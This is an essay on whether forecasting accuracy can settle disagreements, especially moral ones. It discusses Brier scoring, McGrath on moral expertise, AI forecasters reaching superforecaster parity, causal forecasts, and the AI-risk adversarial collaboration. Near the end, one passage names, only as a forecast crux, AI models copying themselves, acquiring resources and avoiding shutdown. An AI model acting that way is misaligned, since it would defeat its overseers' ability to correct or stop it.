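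These findings depend partly on how the model classifies errors. It counts overconfidence as noise, because random errors tend to push forecasts too close to 0% or 100%. The bold forecaster who said 90% or 10% has a calibration error in Murphy's formula but no bias in the BIN model, since those forecasts average 50% and half of the events happened. If people followed the tutorial's warning against overconfidence, the model would record the improvement as less noise, even though many psychologists would call overconfidence a bias. The noise term could also include systematic effects missing from the model, though the researchers' tests on simulated data make this less likely to explain the whole result.

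If much of the difference between people's forecasts is noise, training, discussion and averaging can reduce many disagreements in belief without any new facts.

### From accuracy to authority

The tournament's questions ranged from bond yields to the Syrian civil war, Arctic sea ice and Ebola. The sponsors wanted this variety so they could measure a general ability that depended as little as possible on specialist knowledge. The variety doesn't show that the ability extends to questions of value, because every question in the BIN analysis closed within 180 days, and then everyone could see the answer. It is uncertain whether the ability extends even to forecasts about the distant future.

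A Brier score requires a question that will have an answer Ann and Ben both accept, such as "Will more than 20 people die on the county's roads next year?" They will have no such answer to "Is a life worth 500,000 hours?", so there is no 0 or 1 to subtract from anyone's forecast. Researchers could use a majority vote or a court's ruling as the answer, but they would then be measuring how well people predict voters or judges.

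Error analysis has the same limit, because the BIN model defines information and noise by their relation to the outcome. Suppose Ben values a life at 250,000 hours on Monday and 400,000 on Friday. Without a right answer, nobody can say whether he was being erratic or had learned something. Even if there is a right answer, as a moral realist may insist, the realist would have to know it to score Ben, and people who disagreed with it would reject the score.

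A forecaster's aims do not affect the score either. A doctor and a poisoner may agree exactly on the chance that a dose will kill. Ann and Ben could have identical scores, even a perfect 0, and still vote differently on the speed limit.

Good forecasters might still tend to have better values. They may be more willing to consider objections or notice inconsistencies, and if there are moral truths, such habits could help people find them. But a forecasting record alone can't show that good forecasters have better values. To show that, someone would have to compare the moral views of accurate and inaccurate forecasters with the correct ones.

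### Values in the questions

People who write forecasting questions have to make some value judgements. One ForecastBench question, from a public forecasting platform, asked whether hostilities between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 "uniformed casualties", including at least one death. The answer would be the same whether no civilians died or ten thousand did. This may be for good practical reasons, since armies count their own losses, but someone who mainly cares about civilians could forecast the question perfectly and learn little about what matters to them.

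Defining "catastrophe" requires more such choices. Suppose a question defines it as an event that kills at least a million people within a year. That excludes a famine that kills 900,000, a flood that leaves 50 million people homeless but kills few, and a slow poisoning that kills two million over a decade. Two forecasters might agree that there is a 3% chance of a catastrophe on this definition but disagree about whether it covers the outcomes most worth preventing. "Harm" is even harder to define, because people disagree about whether offence, lost privacy or the suffering of animals should count. Once the question's writer has settled on a definition, whether an outcome meets it is a question of fact.

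Scoring forecasts also involves choices about how much each question and each kind of error matters. The Brier score gives the same penalty for the same error on any question, and ForecastBench has asked about swimming records as well as wars. The score also treats misses and false alarms alike. Someone who gives a flood a 20% chance when it happens gets a penalty of 0.64, and so does someone who gives it 80% when it doesn't. A mayor deciding whether to evacuate a town may think a missed flood is far worse than a false alarm. The score need not reflect this, because the mayor can take a forecaster's honest probability and apply her own view of how bad each error would be. But a good score doesn't show that the forecaster has any special skill at making that judgment.

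### McGrath's missing check

The philosopher Sarah McGrath asked in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Expertise* (2008) whether anyone could identify experts on questions of value. She left open the possibility that some people are much better than others at answering moral questions, but claimed that we are in no position to tell who they are, even if we are among them (Sherman 2014, *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*).

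McGrath used a test from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. If my belief conflicts with yours, and I have no more reason to suspect a mistake in your mind than in my own, then my belief isn't knowledge. McGrath thought that our views on hotly contested moral questions fail this test. People also argue about evolution, but there a layperson can point to a consensus among experts. In ethics, she said, we have no uncontroversial "independent check" on who gets things right, and philosophers who study moral questions closely have not come to agree. People even disagree about what good training would be, such as whether it would consist of ethics courses or of an upbringing by virtuous people who spend little time on arguments.

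In *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of their bioethics podcast, Pierson and Gibert asked McGrath whether the way to recognise a moral expert depends on which method in ethics one accepts. McGrath contrasted moral experts with weather forecasters. She said people can check a weather app by going outside, without consulting another app, but have to use their own moral judgement to judge between Peter Singer, a utilitarian, and Christine Korsgaard, a follower of Kant.

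McGrath also distinguishes two reasons for accepting someone's moral opinion. A student may believe a history professor who says that one Nazi was the worst of all, because the professor knows more about what each of them did. McGrath calls this impure moral deference. Pure moral deference means accepting someone's opinion because they have better moral judgement, even though they have no more non-moral information. Her example is a man who knows all the facts about factory farming and sees nothing wrong with eating meat, but believes it is wrong because his wife says so. A good forecasting record can justify impure deference. If Ann has proved better at predicting road deaths, Ben should listen when she says that the speed limit is worth having because it will save ten lives. But her record gives him no reason to adopt her view of how many hours a life is worth.

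*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers a related explanation, that the husband seems odd because he appears to defer to someone no better placed to judge than he is. People also find this strange in factual matters, such as when a mathematician defers to an equally good one who disagrees.

### Replies to McGrath

*McGrath on Moral Knowledge* (King 2011) argued that McGrath's key premise is unsupported and probably false. People can sometimes find a reason to suspect error without knowing who the experts are. King's example was the abolitionists, who had good reason to think that money from the slave trade was distorting their opponents' judgement. McGrath accepted this, but challenged critics to name a current controversy in which one side clearly depends on bad arguments, false information or obvious bias.

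Sherman tries to meet this challenge for same-sex marriage and equality between men and women. He proposes looking for advantages in judgement that almost everyone would recognise on reflection, including people who lack them. One example is being willing to consider that you might be wrong, since people who refuse to do so will almost certainly keep their mistakes. Nearly everyone also thinks that people in the past resisted some moral reform for too long, which is a reason to suspect a bias towards existing customs. Sherman believes that most people who avoid such faults agree with him on both issues.

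This is a reasonable way to look for errors, and it doesn't assume the answer to the moral question. But Sherman has no survey showing who is free of these faults, and he says that part of his case rests on his own impression. No one has independently checked that a particular bias makes moral views less accurate, so the support comes from how bias distorts judgement in other areas. Such evidence can lower someone's confidence in an opponent's view, but it is much weaker than a track record.

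Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* describes the problem more generally. A cognitive island is a subject in which a person needs expertise to recognise other experts. Outsiders can't test for expertise directly, or indirectly through a related subject where they do have a test. Particle physics isn't an island, because most people can't judge a physics paper but can see that nuclear reactors work, and nuclear engineers rely on particle physics. Nguyen thinks morality is a plausible island, because no other field seems to depend on its results.

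McGrath thinks morality differs from other subjects only in degree. In the podcast she suggests that unrest is some evidence that a society is unjust, which would give morality at least a weak link to things people can observe. But unrest can also follow a just reform. Slaveholders who lost their slaves were aggrieved, and some were ready to fight. Observers therefore need a moral view to decide which unrest is evidence of injustice.

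Michael Cholbi argued that moral experts would be useless as advisers, since only people who did not need advice could recognise an expert. Nguyen replies that most people are somewhere between being unable to recognise an expert and needing no advice. Someone may have a friend who reaches the same moral conclusions much faster, or who is a good judge in general and lacks one of their blind spots. They may also have an adviser whose arguments repeatedly show them that their earlier views were naive. So people can have good private reasons to think someone else's moral judgement is better than their own.

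These reasons won't settle a dispute between people who start with very different moral views, because each will choose advisers by their own standards. Nguyen warns that a member of the Ku Klux Klan will probably choose a bad adviser, who will make his views worse and his next choice of adviser worse still. The parties to a dispute need a "public license", a way of identifying experts that they all accept. Nguyen agrees with McGrath that morality has none, at least while people disagree about it as much as they do.

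Superforecasters can establish their expertise without anyone first agreeing on a theory of politics. Cholbi (2018) argues in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* that moral experts do need the correct moral theory. If utilitarianism is correct, for example, they must accept it and use it to support their advice. People who disagree about the theory will then disagree about who the experts are. Cholbi also notes that someone could know a great deal about morality without others being justified in trusting them.

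People might judge a moral outlook by whether its adherents were ahead of their time. Jeremy Bentham defended the interests of animals and John Stuart Mill the rights of women, and McGrath accepts that such successes count in favour of their utilitarian outlook, though she adds that one would also have to check the records of its rivals. But this method scores past thinkers by how far they agree with present opinion, so it can persuade only those who already think present opinion is right about those issues.

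### Tests of coherence

Even without an agreed answer to a moral question, a researcher could check whether a person's answers are consistent with each other. For probabilities, consistency has a proven connection with accuracy. Suppose Ben gives rain a 60% chance and dry weather a 60% chance. Whatever happens, his squared errors will add up to 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If he had said 50% for each, they would add up to 0.50. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that if a set of probabilities breaks the rules of probability, some other set obeys them and gets a better Brier score whatever happens.

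Inconsistent values can be wasteful in a similar way. Suppose Ben supports railway barriers that take 500,000 hours per life saved but rejects a speed limit that takes 300,000. If each takes 3 million hours in total, the barriers save six lives and the speed limit would save ten, so he could save four more lives for the same time by reversing both choices. If lives and hours are all he cares about, he has made a mistake by his own standards.

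But a view can pass a coherence test and still be wrong. Someone who gives rain a 100% chance and dry weather 0% is coherent and may be completely wrong. If Ann applies a rate of 500,000 hours per life to every decision and Ben applies 250,000, both will pass. The philosopher David Killoren argues that defenders of slavery could have put their views into a logically consistent form, and Sherman agrees that most of them probably could have. A richer test might be whether a few principles unify a view, and Sherman thinks opponents of slavery might do better on it. However, philosophers disagree about whether to give up intuitions for a more unified theory, so the choice of test would also be disputed.

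Such tests may also favour people with simple values. A person who cares only about saving time will rarely contradict himself, while someone who tries to balance lives, time, fairness and the beauty of a wood has many more chances to do so.

### Predicting one's own later judgement

McGrath suggests another test. If you and I have often disagreed about moral questions, and I have usually come to agree with you after more reflection, experience or discussion, I may have reason to think you are more likely to be right when we disagree now. This test uses my later judgement in place of the missing outcome.

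Researchers could score this by asking Ben today for the probability that, after a month of reading and discussion, he will value a life at more than 300,000 hours. At the end of the month, they would calculate the Brier score of his forecast as usual. If he gives a high probability and expects the reading to improve his judgement, he has some reason to change his valuation of a life now.

The score would measure how well Ben predicts his own later view, and he could get a perfect score by saying 0% and refusing to reconsider. His later view may also be worse, because he may be tired, frightened or swayed by a persuasive friend. The organisers could require him to hear good arguments from both sides, but they would have to decide which arguments are good and how much time each deserves.

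The risk is greater if an adviser earns authority by predicting which view Ben will come to hold. A manipulative adviser could forecast that Ben will agree with her and then talk him into it. Even with honest advisers, Ann and Ben might come to agree with different ones, and two advisers who disagreed would then both have good scores.

### Predicting other people's answers

Researchers could also ask people to predict how others will answer a moral question. A forecaster might say that 60% of a county's residents would accept a longer drive to save a life, and a survey would then check the forecast. The question has a correct answer, but that answer only describes people's attitudes. Someone who despised the majority's values could still predict them perfectly. Advertisers, swindlers and mediators all benefit from this skill.

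The MIT economist Dražen Prelec helped develop a subtler method, in which people give their own answer and predict everyone else's. The method then selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Suppose 60% of people say Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and 40% say Harrisburg, but on average people predict that 75% will say Philadelphia and 25% Harrisburg. Harrisburg is more popular than predicted, so the method correctly selects it. It works because people who know the capital is Harrisburg also know that many others will get it wrong, while those who say Philadelphia expect nearly everyone to agree.

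A moral view could also be surprisingly popular because its supporters hide it. If 40% of people privately approve of something and others expect only 25% to, many of the 40% may have kept quiet out of embarrassment or fear. The result would correct a false belief about public opinion. It would be evidence that the 40% were right only if we had some reason to think they had noticed a moral fact the others had missed, as the people who answered Harrisburg had learned a fact about Pennsylvania.

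## How well people and AI systems now predict outcomes

A few years of crash records would show whether Ben's prediction about deaths was right, but nobody can check whether he is right about how many hours a life is worth. If Ann and Ben both trusted a forecaster with a good enough record more than they trusted themselves, that forecaster could settle the factual part of their dispute before those records exist.

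### From experts to superforecasters

In the 1980s the American psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that Tetlock responded by collecting predictions and waiting to see whether they came true. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living gave him more than 80,000 probability estimates. A typical question had three possible answers, such as growth speeding up, slowing down or staying much the same. On average the experts did little or no better than someone who gave each answer an equal chance.

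Liberal and conservative experts were about equally accurate, and their style of thinking mattered more than their politics. Tetlock called experts who explained everything with one big idea "hedgehogs" and those who drew on many smaller ideas "foxes". The foxes forecast better. The worst forecasts came from hedgehogs with extreme views making long-term predictions about their own specialty.

If these experts' ideology was almost unrelated to their accuracy, knowing that one of them forecast well would hardly have helped anyone guess how he or she voted. This is some evidence that skill at prediction doesn't make people's politics more alike, but it is limited because few of the experts had much skill, and because "liberal" and "conservative" are rough labels for mixtures of beliefs and values.

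The Good Judgment Project then showed that some people can forecast well. Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that the project's combined forecasts beat the tournament control group's by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. About 70% of superforecasters kept that rank from one year to the next, which would be very unlikely by luck alone.

### AI systems reach the same level

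The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions are "dataset questions", which a program generates from published figures such as share prices. The other half are "market questions", taken from prediction markets and forecasting websites. AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that a system built by the company Cassi AI had scored above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, the first AI to do so.

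Across all questions, Cassi's system was very slightly less accurate than the superforecasters. If they were equally accurate, luck alone would put the system at least that far behind 41% of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also too close to the superforecasters for the test to show a difference. These results don't prove that the systems are as accurate as the superforecasters, and the institute says only that parity is likely.

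The best human and AI forecasters do much better than guesswork but are still far from perfect. ForecastBench now converts Brier scores into an index on which a perfect forecaster gets 100 and someone who always says 50% gets 50. Harford reports autumn 2026 scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models with no special preparation. A forecaster could score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to everything that happened and 31.1% to everything that didn't.

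The forecasting website Metaculus runs a second comparison, FutureEval, in which people and AI systems answer the same new questions. In the spring 2026 round, ten professional forecasters with excellent records on the site answered 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter. Metaculus compared their combined forecasts with those of the ten best AI bots, which it had picked by their scores on other questions. It hid the professionals' forecasts so the bots couldn't copy them.

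The bots' average score against the professionals rose from about −20 in the second quarter of 2025 to −1.25 in spring 2026, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an average of −0.26 for the summer. The score for a yes-or-no question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability for what happened divided by the professionals' probability. If the professionals give 70% to something that happens, the bots score about −20 by giving it 57% and −0.26 by giving it about 69.8%. Luck alone would separate two equally good teams by at least the summer gap about 94% of the time (p = 0.935).

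The professionals still ranked higher as individuals, taking nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer, including the first four.

Some forecasters have changed their minds as these results came in. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close, and that he had overrated the part of forecasting that depends on judgement. People often use judgement to avoid analysis that would take too long, whereas an AI system can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. For one question, a system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's files. (De Neufville works with Preseen, the company that built it.)

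### Objections to the claim of parity

Good Judgment, a company that grew out of Tetlock's project, published *Not So Fast* eight days after the institute's July announcement. It argues that the superforecasters in this comparison stopped taking part two years ago. They answered ForecastBench's questions once, in July 2024, working largely alone and with little chance to update their forecasts. Superforecasters normally work in teams, which makes them more accurate. The AI systems are answering different, later questions, so the institute has to adjust for how hard each set was.

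The institute had already said that this comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. Much of the objection does not apply to FutureEval, because its professionals forecast this year and could discuss each question for three days. Good Judgment had cited the professionals' large lead on Metaculus as evidence for its position, but that lead had almost vanished by the time Metaculus published its next two rounds.

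One reader of the ForecastBench results complained that the test was unfair to language models because it compares a single model with the median forecast of a group of superforecasters. Such a median is usually more accurate than any one member's forecast, as a commenter on Bastani and colleagues' announcement pointed out. This objection is weaker for the leading systems, which combine the forecasts of several models.

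A more serious doubt is whether entries on ForecastBench do better than the market prices they are shown. With each market question, the benchmark supplies the market's price from ten days before forecasts are due, which is itself a good forecast. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data, compares entries with that price. Of 527 entries, 442 did clearly worse. Only two, Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median, came close to showing that they had done better. With so many entries, one would expect about two to look that good by chance. But other people had singled out these two before Dominus ran the test, so luck is a less convincing explanation.

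Simple systems predict much better when they are given the market price. The institute gave its own basic models the same questions with and without the price. On the market questions, they scored 51.5 without it, barely above the 50 for always answering 50%. With it they scored 68.1, still less than the 70.9 they would have earned by submitting the price as their forecast. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) found that leading language models also added almost nothing to the price over 25 rounds, while superforecasters added far more in the one round available for them.

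Specialised systems seem to do better than this. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater and tested on 1,610 questions from a prediction market. The system was slightly less accurate than the market, but combining its forecasts with the market's gave better results than the market alone, so its forecasts must have contained some information that the market's lacked.

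No market covers deaths on Ann and Ben's county roads, or most of the other outcomes that people argue about locally. So even someone who only wants a good forecast, and doesn't mind if an AI system copied it from a market, needs to know how well the system forecasts when there is no price to copy. The evidence that AI systems do this well is weaker than the headline scores suggest.

Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in the dispute. It says language models haven't equalled superforecasters in its client work, but that claim deserves less weight because of this interest, and because Good Judgment calls the sample small and gives no figures. Its favourite examples also call for caution. In September 2025 its forecasters put the chance of an American interest-rate cut at 100% while market prices implied a chance in the low 90s, and the cut came,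 but one success is weak evidence of better calibration. Its complaint about the 2024 baseline is credible despite its commercial interest, because the institute accepts the same point. Bridgewater and Preseen have commercial interests on the other side.

### Borrowing a forecast

AI forecasts are cheap and fast. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while an AI system will answer any question on demand. Ann and Ben could each ask the same system about the speed limit and adopt its answer.

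However, they would both have to trust it. A good public record should help, but a few powerful companies control many of these systems. Harford doesn't find the prospect of relying on them reassuring, because people also use predictions to shape the future. Someone who suspects that a company wants a particular policy has a reason to doubt its forecasts about that policy, even if its forecasts about football and share prices are excellent.

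Ann and Ben might also miss a benefit of forecasting if they read predictions instead of making their own. Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation, presumably because good forecasting requires an open mind.

### What happens if a policy is adopted

Most of the questions in these tests ask for plain forecasts, such as how many people will die on the county's roads next year. Ann and Ben need to know what would happen if the county lowered the limit. A forecast that assumes some condition like this is called a conditional forecast. But they want to know how many deaths the lower limit would prevent, and a conditional forecast may not tell them that, so they need a causal forecast.

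Suppose next year the roads are equally likely to be dangerous or ordinary. In a dangerous year, 30 people would die under the old limit and 25 under the lower one. In an ordinary year, 15 would die under the old limit and 10 under the lower one. The lower limit saves five lives in either case. But the council is more likely to lower the limit if it sees signs of danger, so the chance that it does is 80% before a dangerous year and 20% before an ordinary one.

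If the council lowers the limit, there is an 80% chance that the year is a dangerous one, so the expected number of deaths is 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 10 = 22. If it keeps the old limit, that chance is 20%, and the expected number is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 15 = 18. Both conditional forecasts are correct, but anyone who compared them would wrongly conclude that the safer limit causes four extra deaths a year.

In Alexander's example, a forecaster might correctly say that the economy is more likely to be bad if the Democrats win the next election, because a slump under the Republicans tends to turn voters against them. That doesn't mean a Democratic victory would harm the economy.

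One remedy is to forecast separately for each set of background conditions. If Ann and Ben compare dangerous years only with each other, and do the same for ordinary years, they get the right answer, which is five lives. Real cases involve many conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team, but an AI system could forecast them all at modest cost. At least one company already does something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works.

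The method also depends on choosing the right conditions. The answer will still be wrong if the forecaster leaves out something that affects both the council's decision and the number of deaths, or holds constant something the policy is meant to change. For example, comparing years in which people drive equally fast would hide most of the benefit of a speed limit.

Conditional forecasts are harder to score than plain ones. If a council keeps its old speed limit, no one will find out how many people would have died under the new one, and prediction markets have to refund bets whose conditions aren't met. Causal forecasts are harder still, because they compare two versions of the same year and only one of them happens. A council could sometimes estimate the effect by choosing at random which roads get the lower limit, but governments can't assign wars or elections at random.

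The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on plain ones. Experts who spoke to Alexander expected gradual improvement and thought that AI systems were still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions. The institute is also using Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations, to test causal forecasts. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and replay it many times to measure what that decision caused. The game is much simpler than a real country, but the tests may at least show how much accuracy forecasters lose when they move from plain to causal questions.

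Policy disputes usually depend on causal questions, and neither people nor AI systems have much of a track record in answering those. If Ann distrusts a system's estimate of how many lives the limit would save, the system's excellent scores on plain forecasting questions give her only some reason to trust the estimate. De Neufville adds that a single probability is of little use to decision-makers, who also need to know why an outcome is likely and what would make it less likely.

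### Forecasts of AI progress

Good forecasters can also all be wrong in the same way. According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year, but it solved one within months.

Alexander cites a long list of similar forecasting errors compiled by the writer Benjamin Todd. Forecasting techniques that work well in other fields seem to fail on AI. Alexander thinks accurate AI forecasts would be useful because many people who work on AI safety already take forecasting seriously and could quickly use the forecasts in AI policy and grantmaking.

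Some experts doubt that forecasters have any special problem with AI. Events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, so a single surprise proves little. The misses are also linked, since faster progress than expected would make nearly all of these forecasts too low at once. But errors in the same direction year after year look like bias, because random errors would include forecasts that were too high as well as too low.

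Superforecasters usually rely heavily on how often similar things have happened before. That works well when the world changes slowly, and it may explain why they did badly on a fast-changing subject. Their general record therefore gives them less authority over disputes about AI than over most others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that they were about as accurate overall as subject specialists on 38 short-term questions from the tournament, which covered AI and other dangers to humanity.

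### When AI advisers agree

People who can't judge a forecast themselves may ask several advisers and feel reassured if they agree. In *When AI Advisors Agree*, Ramdowar (2026) tested whether agreement should reassure them. Ramdowar works for an investment platform and used its old forecasts of how far 232 shares, currencies and other assets would rise or fall over about three months. Each forecast had been made by seven AI advisers with different approaches, such as looking for good value or taking a contrarian view. Ramdowar compared the average of their forecasts with the actual result in 928 cases.

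Over all 928 results, the advisers did no better than a rule that always predicted no change in price. In the quarter of cases where the advisers agreed most, their average forecast was wrong by 10.3 percentage points and the rule was wrong by 9.9. In the quarter where they agreed least, their average forecast was wrong by 21.1 points and the rule by 21.2. The advisers tended to agree about assets whose prices moved less than the others', which are easier for anyone to forecast, so their agreement was no sign that they knew anything useful about those assets.

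The advisers also seemed to predict better when at least six of the seven agreed on whether a price would rise or fall. The direction of their average prediction was then right 53% of the time, compared with 44% when fewer agreed. This advantage disappeared when Ramdowar used the most common prediction among the seven instead, which raised the 44% to 54%.

All seven advisers were versions of Google's Gemini with different instructions, so they probably shared many of the same errors, and advisers built on different models might do better. The study also covers only four overlapping periods in a single year. It is still a useful warning against taking agreement between AI systems as evidence that a dispute is settled. Ann and Ben could each consult a different assistant and get the same number only because both assistants run on the same model.

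Disagreements between AI forecasters can help improve a forecast. Alur and colleagues had several AI agents research each question separately, then had another model read their reasoning and choose a final probability. That model gave too much weight to outliers and did worse than a simple average of the agents' forecasts. Results improved when the researchers told it to identify what the agents disagreed about and search for the answer. The useful searches often checked a claim one agent had made or looked up how often such events usually happen.

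## Studies in which forecasters with opposed views tried to agree

Human forecasters have also tried to settle disputes by working out what caused them, with less success. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which put 172 questions to 169 people, many of them about dangers such as nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI. According to a post Hadshar wrote with the institute, 80 participants were superforecasters and 89 were experts, and they went through four stages of discussion. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts.

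The widest disagreement was over AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much. They often agreed about the next few years of AI but still disagreed about extinction.

Some readers doubted that the tournament was a fair test of persuasion. The writer Scott Alexander suggested that many participants were new to the arguments about AI and extinction, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them alongside a dozen other questions. One participant said that discussion within the teams had declined.

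### Scoring the short-term forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had closed, and superforecasters and experts had done about equally well on them. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be luck. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

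Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters did so by more. Both groups also overestimated progress in green technology, especially the experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50.

Accuracy on these short-term questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risks up to 2100, so forecasters' track records gave very little help in choosing between the 3% and 0.38% estimates.

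A real connection could have gone unnoticed because these questions were a poor test of skill. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. More of the tournament's questions close in 2030 and may separate good forecasters from bad ones more clearly.

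### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues tried again with fewer people and a single topic. They used adversarial collaboration, in which opponents show they can describe each other's views fairly and then agree on what evidence would change their minds.

The researchers recruited 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers, whom they expected to put the chance of a catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, suggested many of the concerned group. All 22 forecast whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

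The participants read background material, argued on an online forum and questioned outside experts. Every two weeks, each sceptic had a video call with a concerned participant, where the two summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

By the end, the concerned group's median had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and about 170 times at the end.

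Even this small change had little to do with the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them.

Other adversarial collaborations seem to have changed more minds. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, researchers asked scholars who had taken part in such projects whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% gave more complicated answers. At least some of those scholars had run new studies with their opponents, whereas the AI forecasters had only arguments and the news.

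Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the lasting disagreement. The participants might have misunderstood each other or engaged too little. They might have disagreed about what would happen by 2030, or only about the longer term. Or they might have disagreed about matters much broader than AI, such as what counts as good evidence.

Misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement. In a survey at the end, each group listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched the ones the other group had written for its own side. For example, both groups said that the sceptics' case rested on how hard it is to kill everyone and on how many things would have to go wrong. But a person can summarise an argument correctly without grasping why anyone finds it convincing, and Rosenberg and colleagues allow that a deeper understanding might take longer.

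### The value of information

To test whether the groups disagreed because they expected different things to happen by 2030, the researchers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes. For each of the most promising ones, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated the implied probability of a catastrophe if the event did not happen.

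Value of information measures how much a person should expect to learn from the answer to a question. In the report's example, someone gives a catastrophe a 25% chance and a crux a 20% chance of coming true. If the crux comes true, their forecast will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, their forecast will rise to 29.7%. The average of the two possible forecasts, weighted by their chances, is 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. This average has to equal the present forecast, because someone who expected the answer to lower their forecast on average should lower it now.

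The question is still worth asking, because the person's forecast will be more accurate once they know the answer. At 25%, their expected Brier score is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Knowing the answer lowers it to 0.2 × (0.062 × 0.938) + 0.8 × (0.297 × 0.703), or about 0.1787. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would lower it to zero, so resolving the crux provides about 5% of the improvement that perfect knowledge would.

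Rosenberg and colleagues used a logarithmic score instead, because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. The logarithmic score also gives about 5% in this example.

The example represents a typical concerned participant's best crux. A typical sceptic's best crux was worth about 10% of perfect knowledge. But people in the same group had different best cruxes, and no question closing by 2030 was worth more than 2.5% to the median member of either group.

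Each group would learn most from hearing that people it already trusted had changed their minds. For the concerned group, the best question was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would say by 2030 that they had halved their estimates of the risk. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. The sceptics' best question was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. Rosenberg and colleagues think that participants would mostly take such a change of mind as a sign that convincing new evidence had appeared, rather than simply defer to these people.

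Some popular topics had no value to the median member of either group. These included whether American economic growth would average 4% a year until 2030, and whether the government would require companies to test AI systems before releasing them.

### Why the best crux closes so little of the gap

Two people can learn a lot from the answer to a question without moving any closer to agreement. The researchers therefore also calculated each question's value of discrimination for all 121 pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. This measures how much the answer should be expected to narrow or widen the gap between the pair's views.

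One of the best questions was whether, by the end of 2030, METR or another organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities would conclude that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The table shows the forecasts of the pair for whom this question had the median effect, a sceptic (alias Blake) and a concerned participant (alias Yael).

| Chance of catastrophe | Now | If METR says yes | If it doesn't |
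|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 0.2% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

Blake gave a "yes" a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. The researchers combined these into a probability of about 22%. Weighting the gaps that would follow a "yes" and a "no" by that probability gives an average of about 21.7 points, one point less than the current 22.7. On the researchers' logarithmic scale, the question removes 5.35% of the disagreement, which they express as a fall to 21.48 points.

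Blake's forecast hardly moves whatever METR finds, so the gap can narrow only if Yael's forecast falls. But Yael's own probabilities imply that it won't fall on average, for the same reason that the person in the earlier example should expect to stay at 25%. The expected narrowing comes entirely from giving some weight to Blake's view that a "yes" is less likely than Yael thinks. If METR says yes, their forecasts will be further apart than before.

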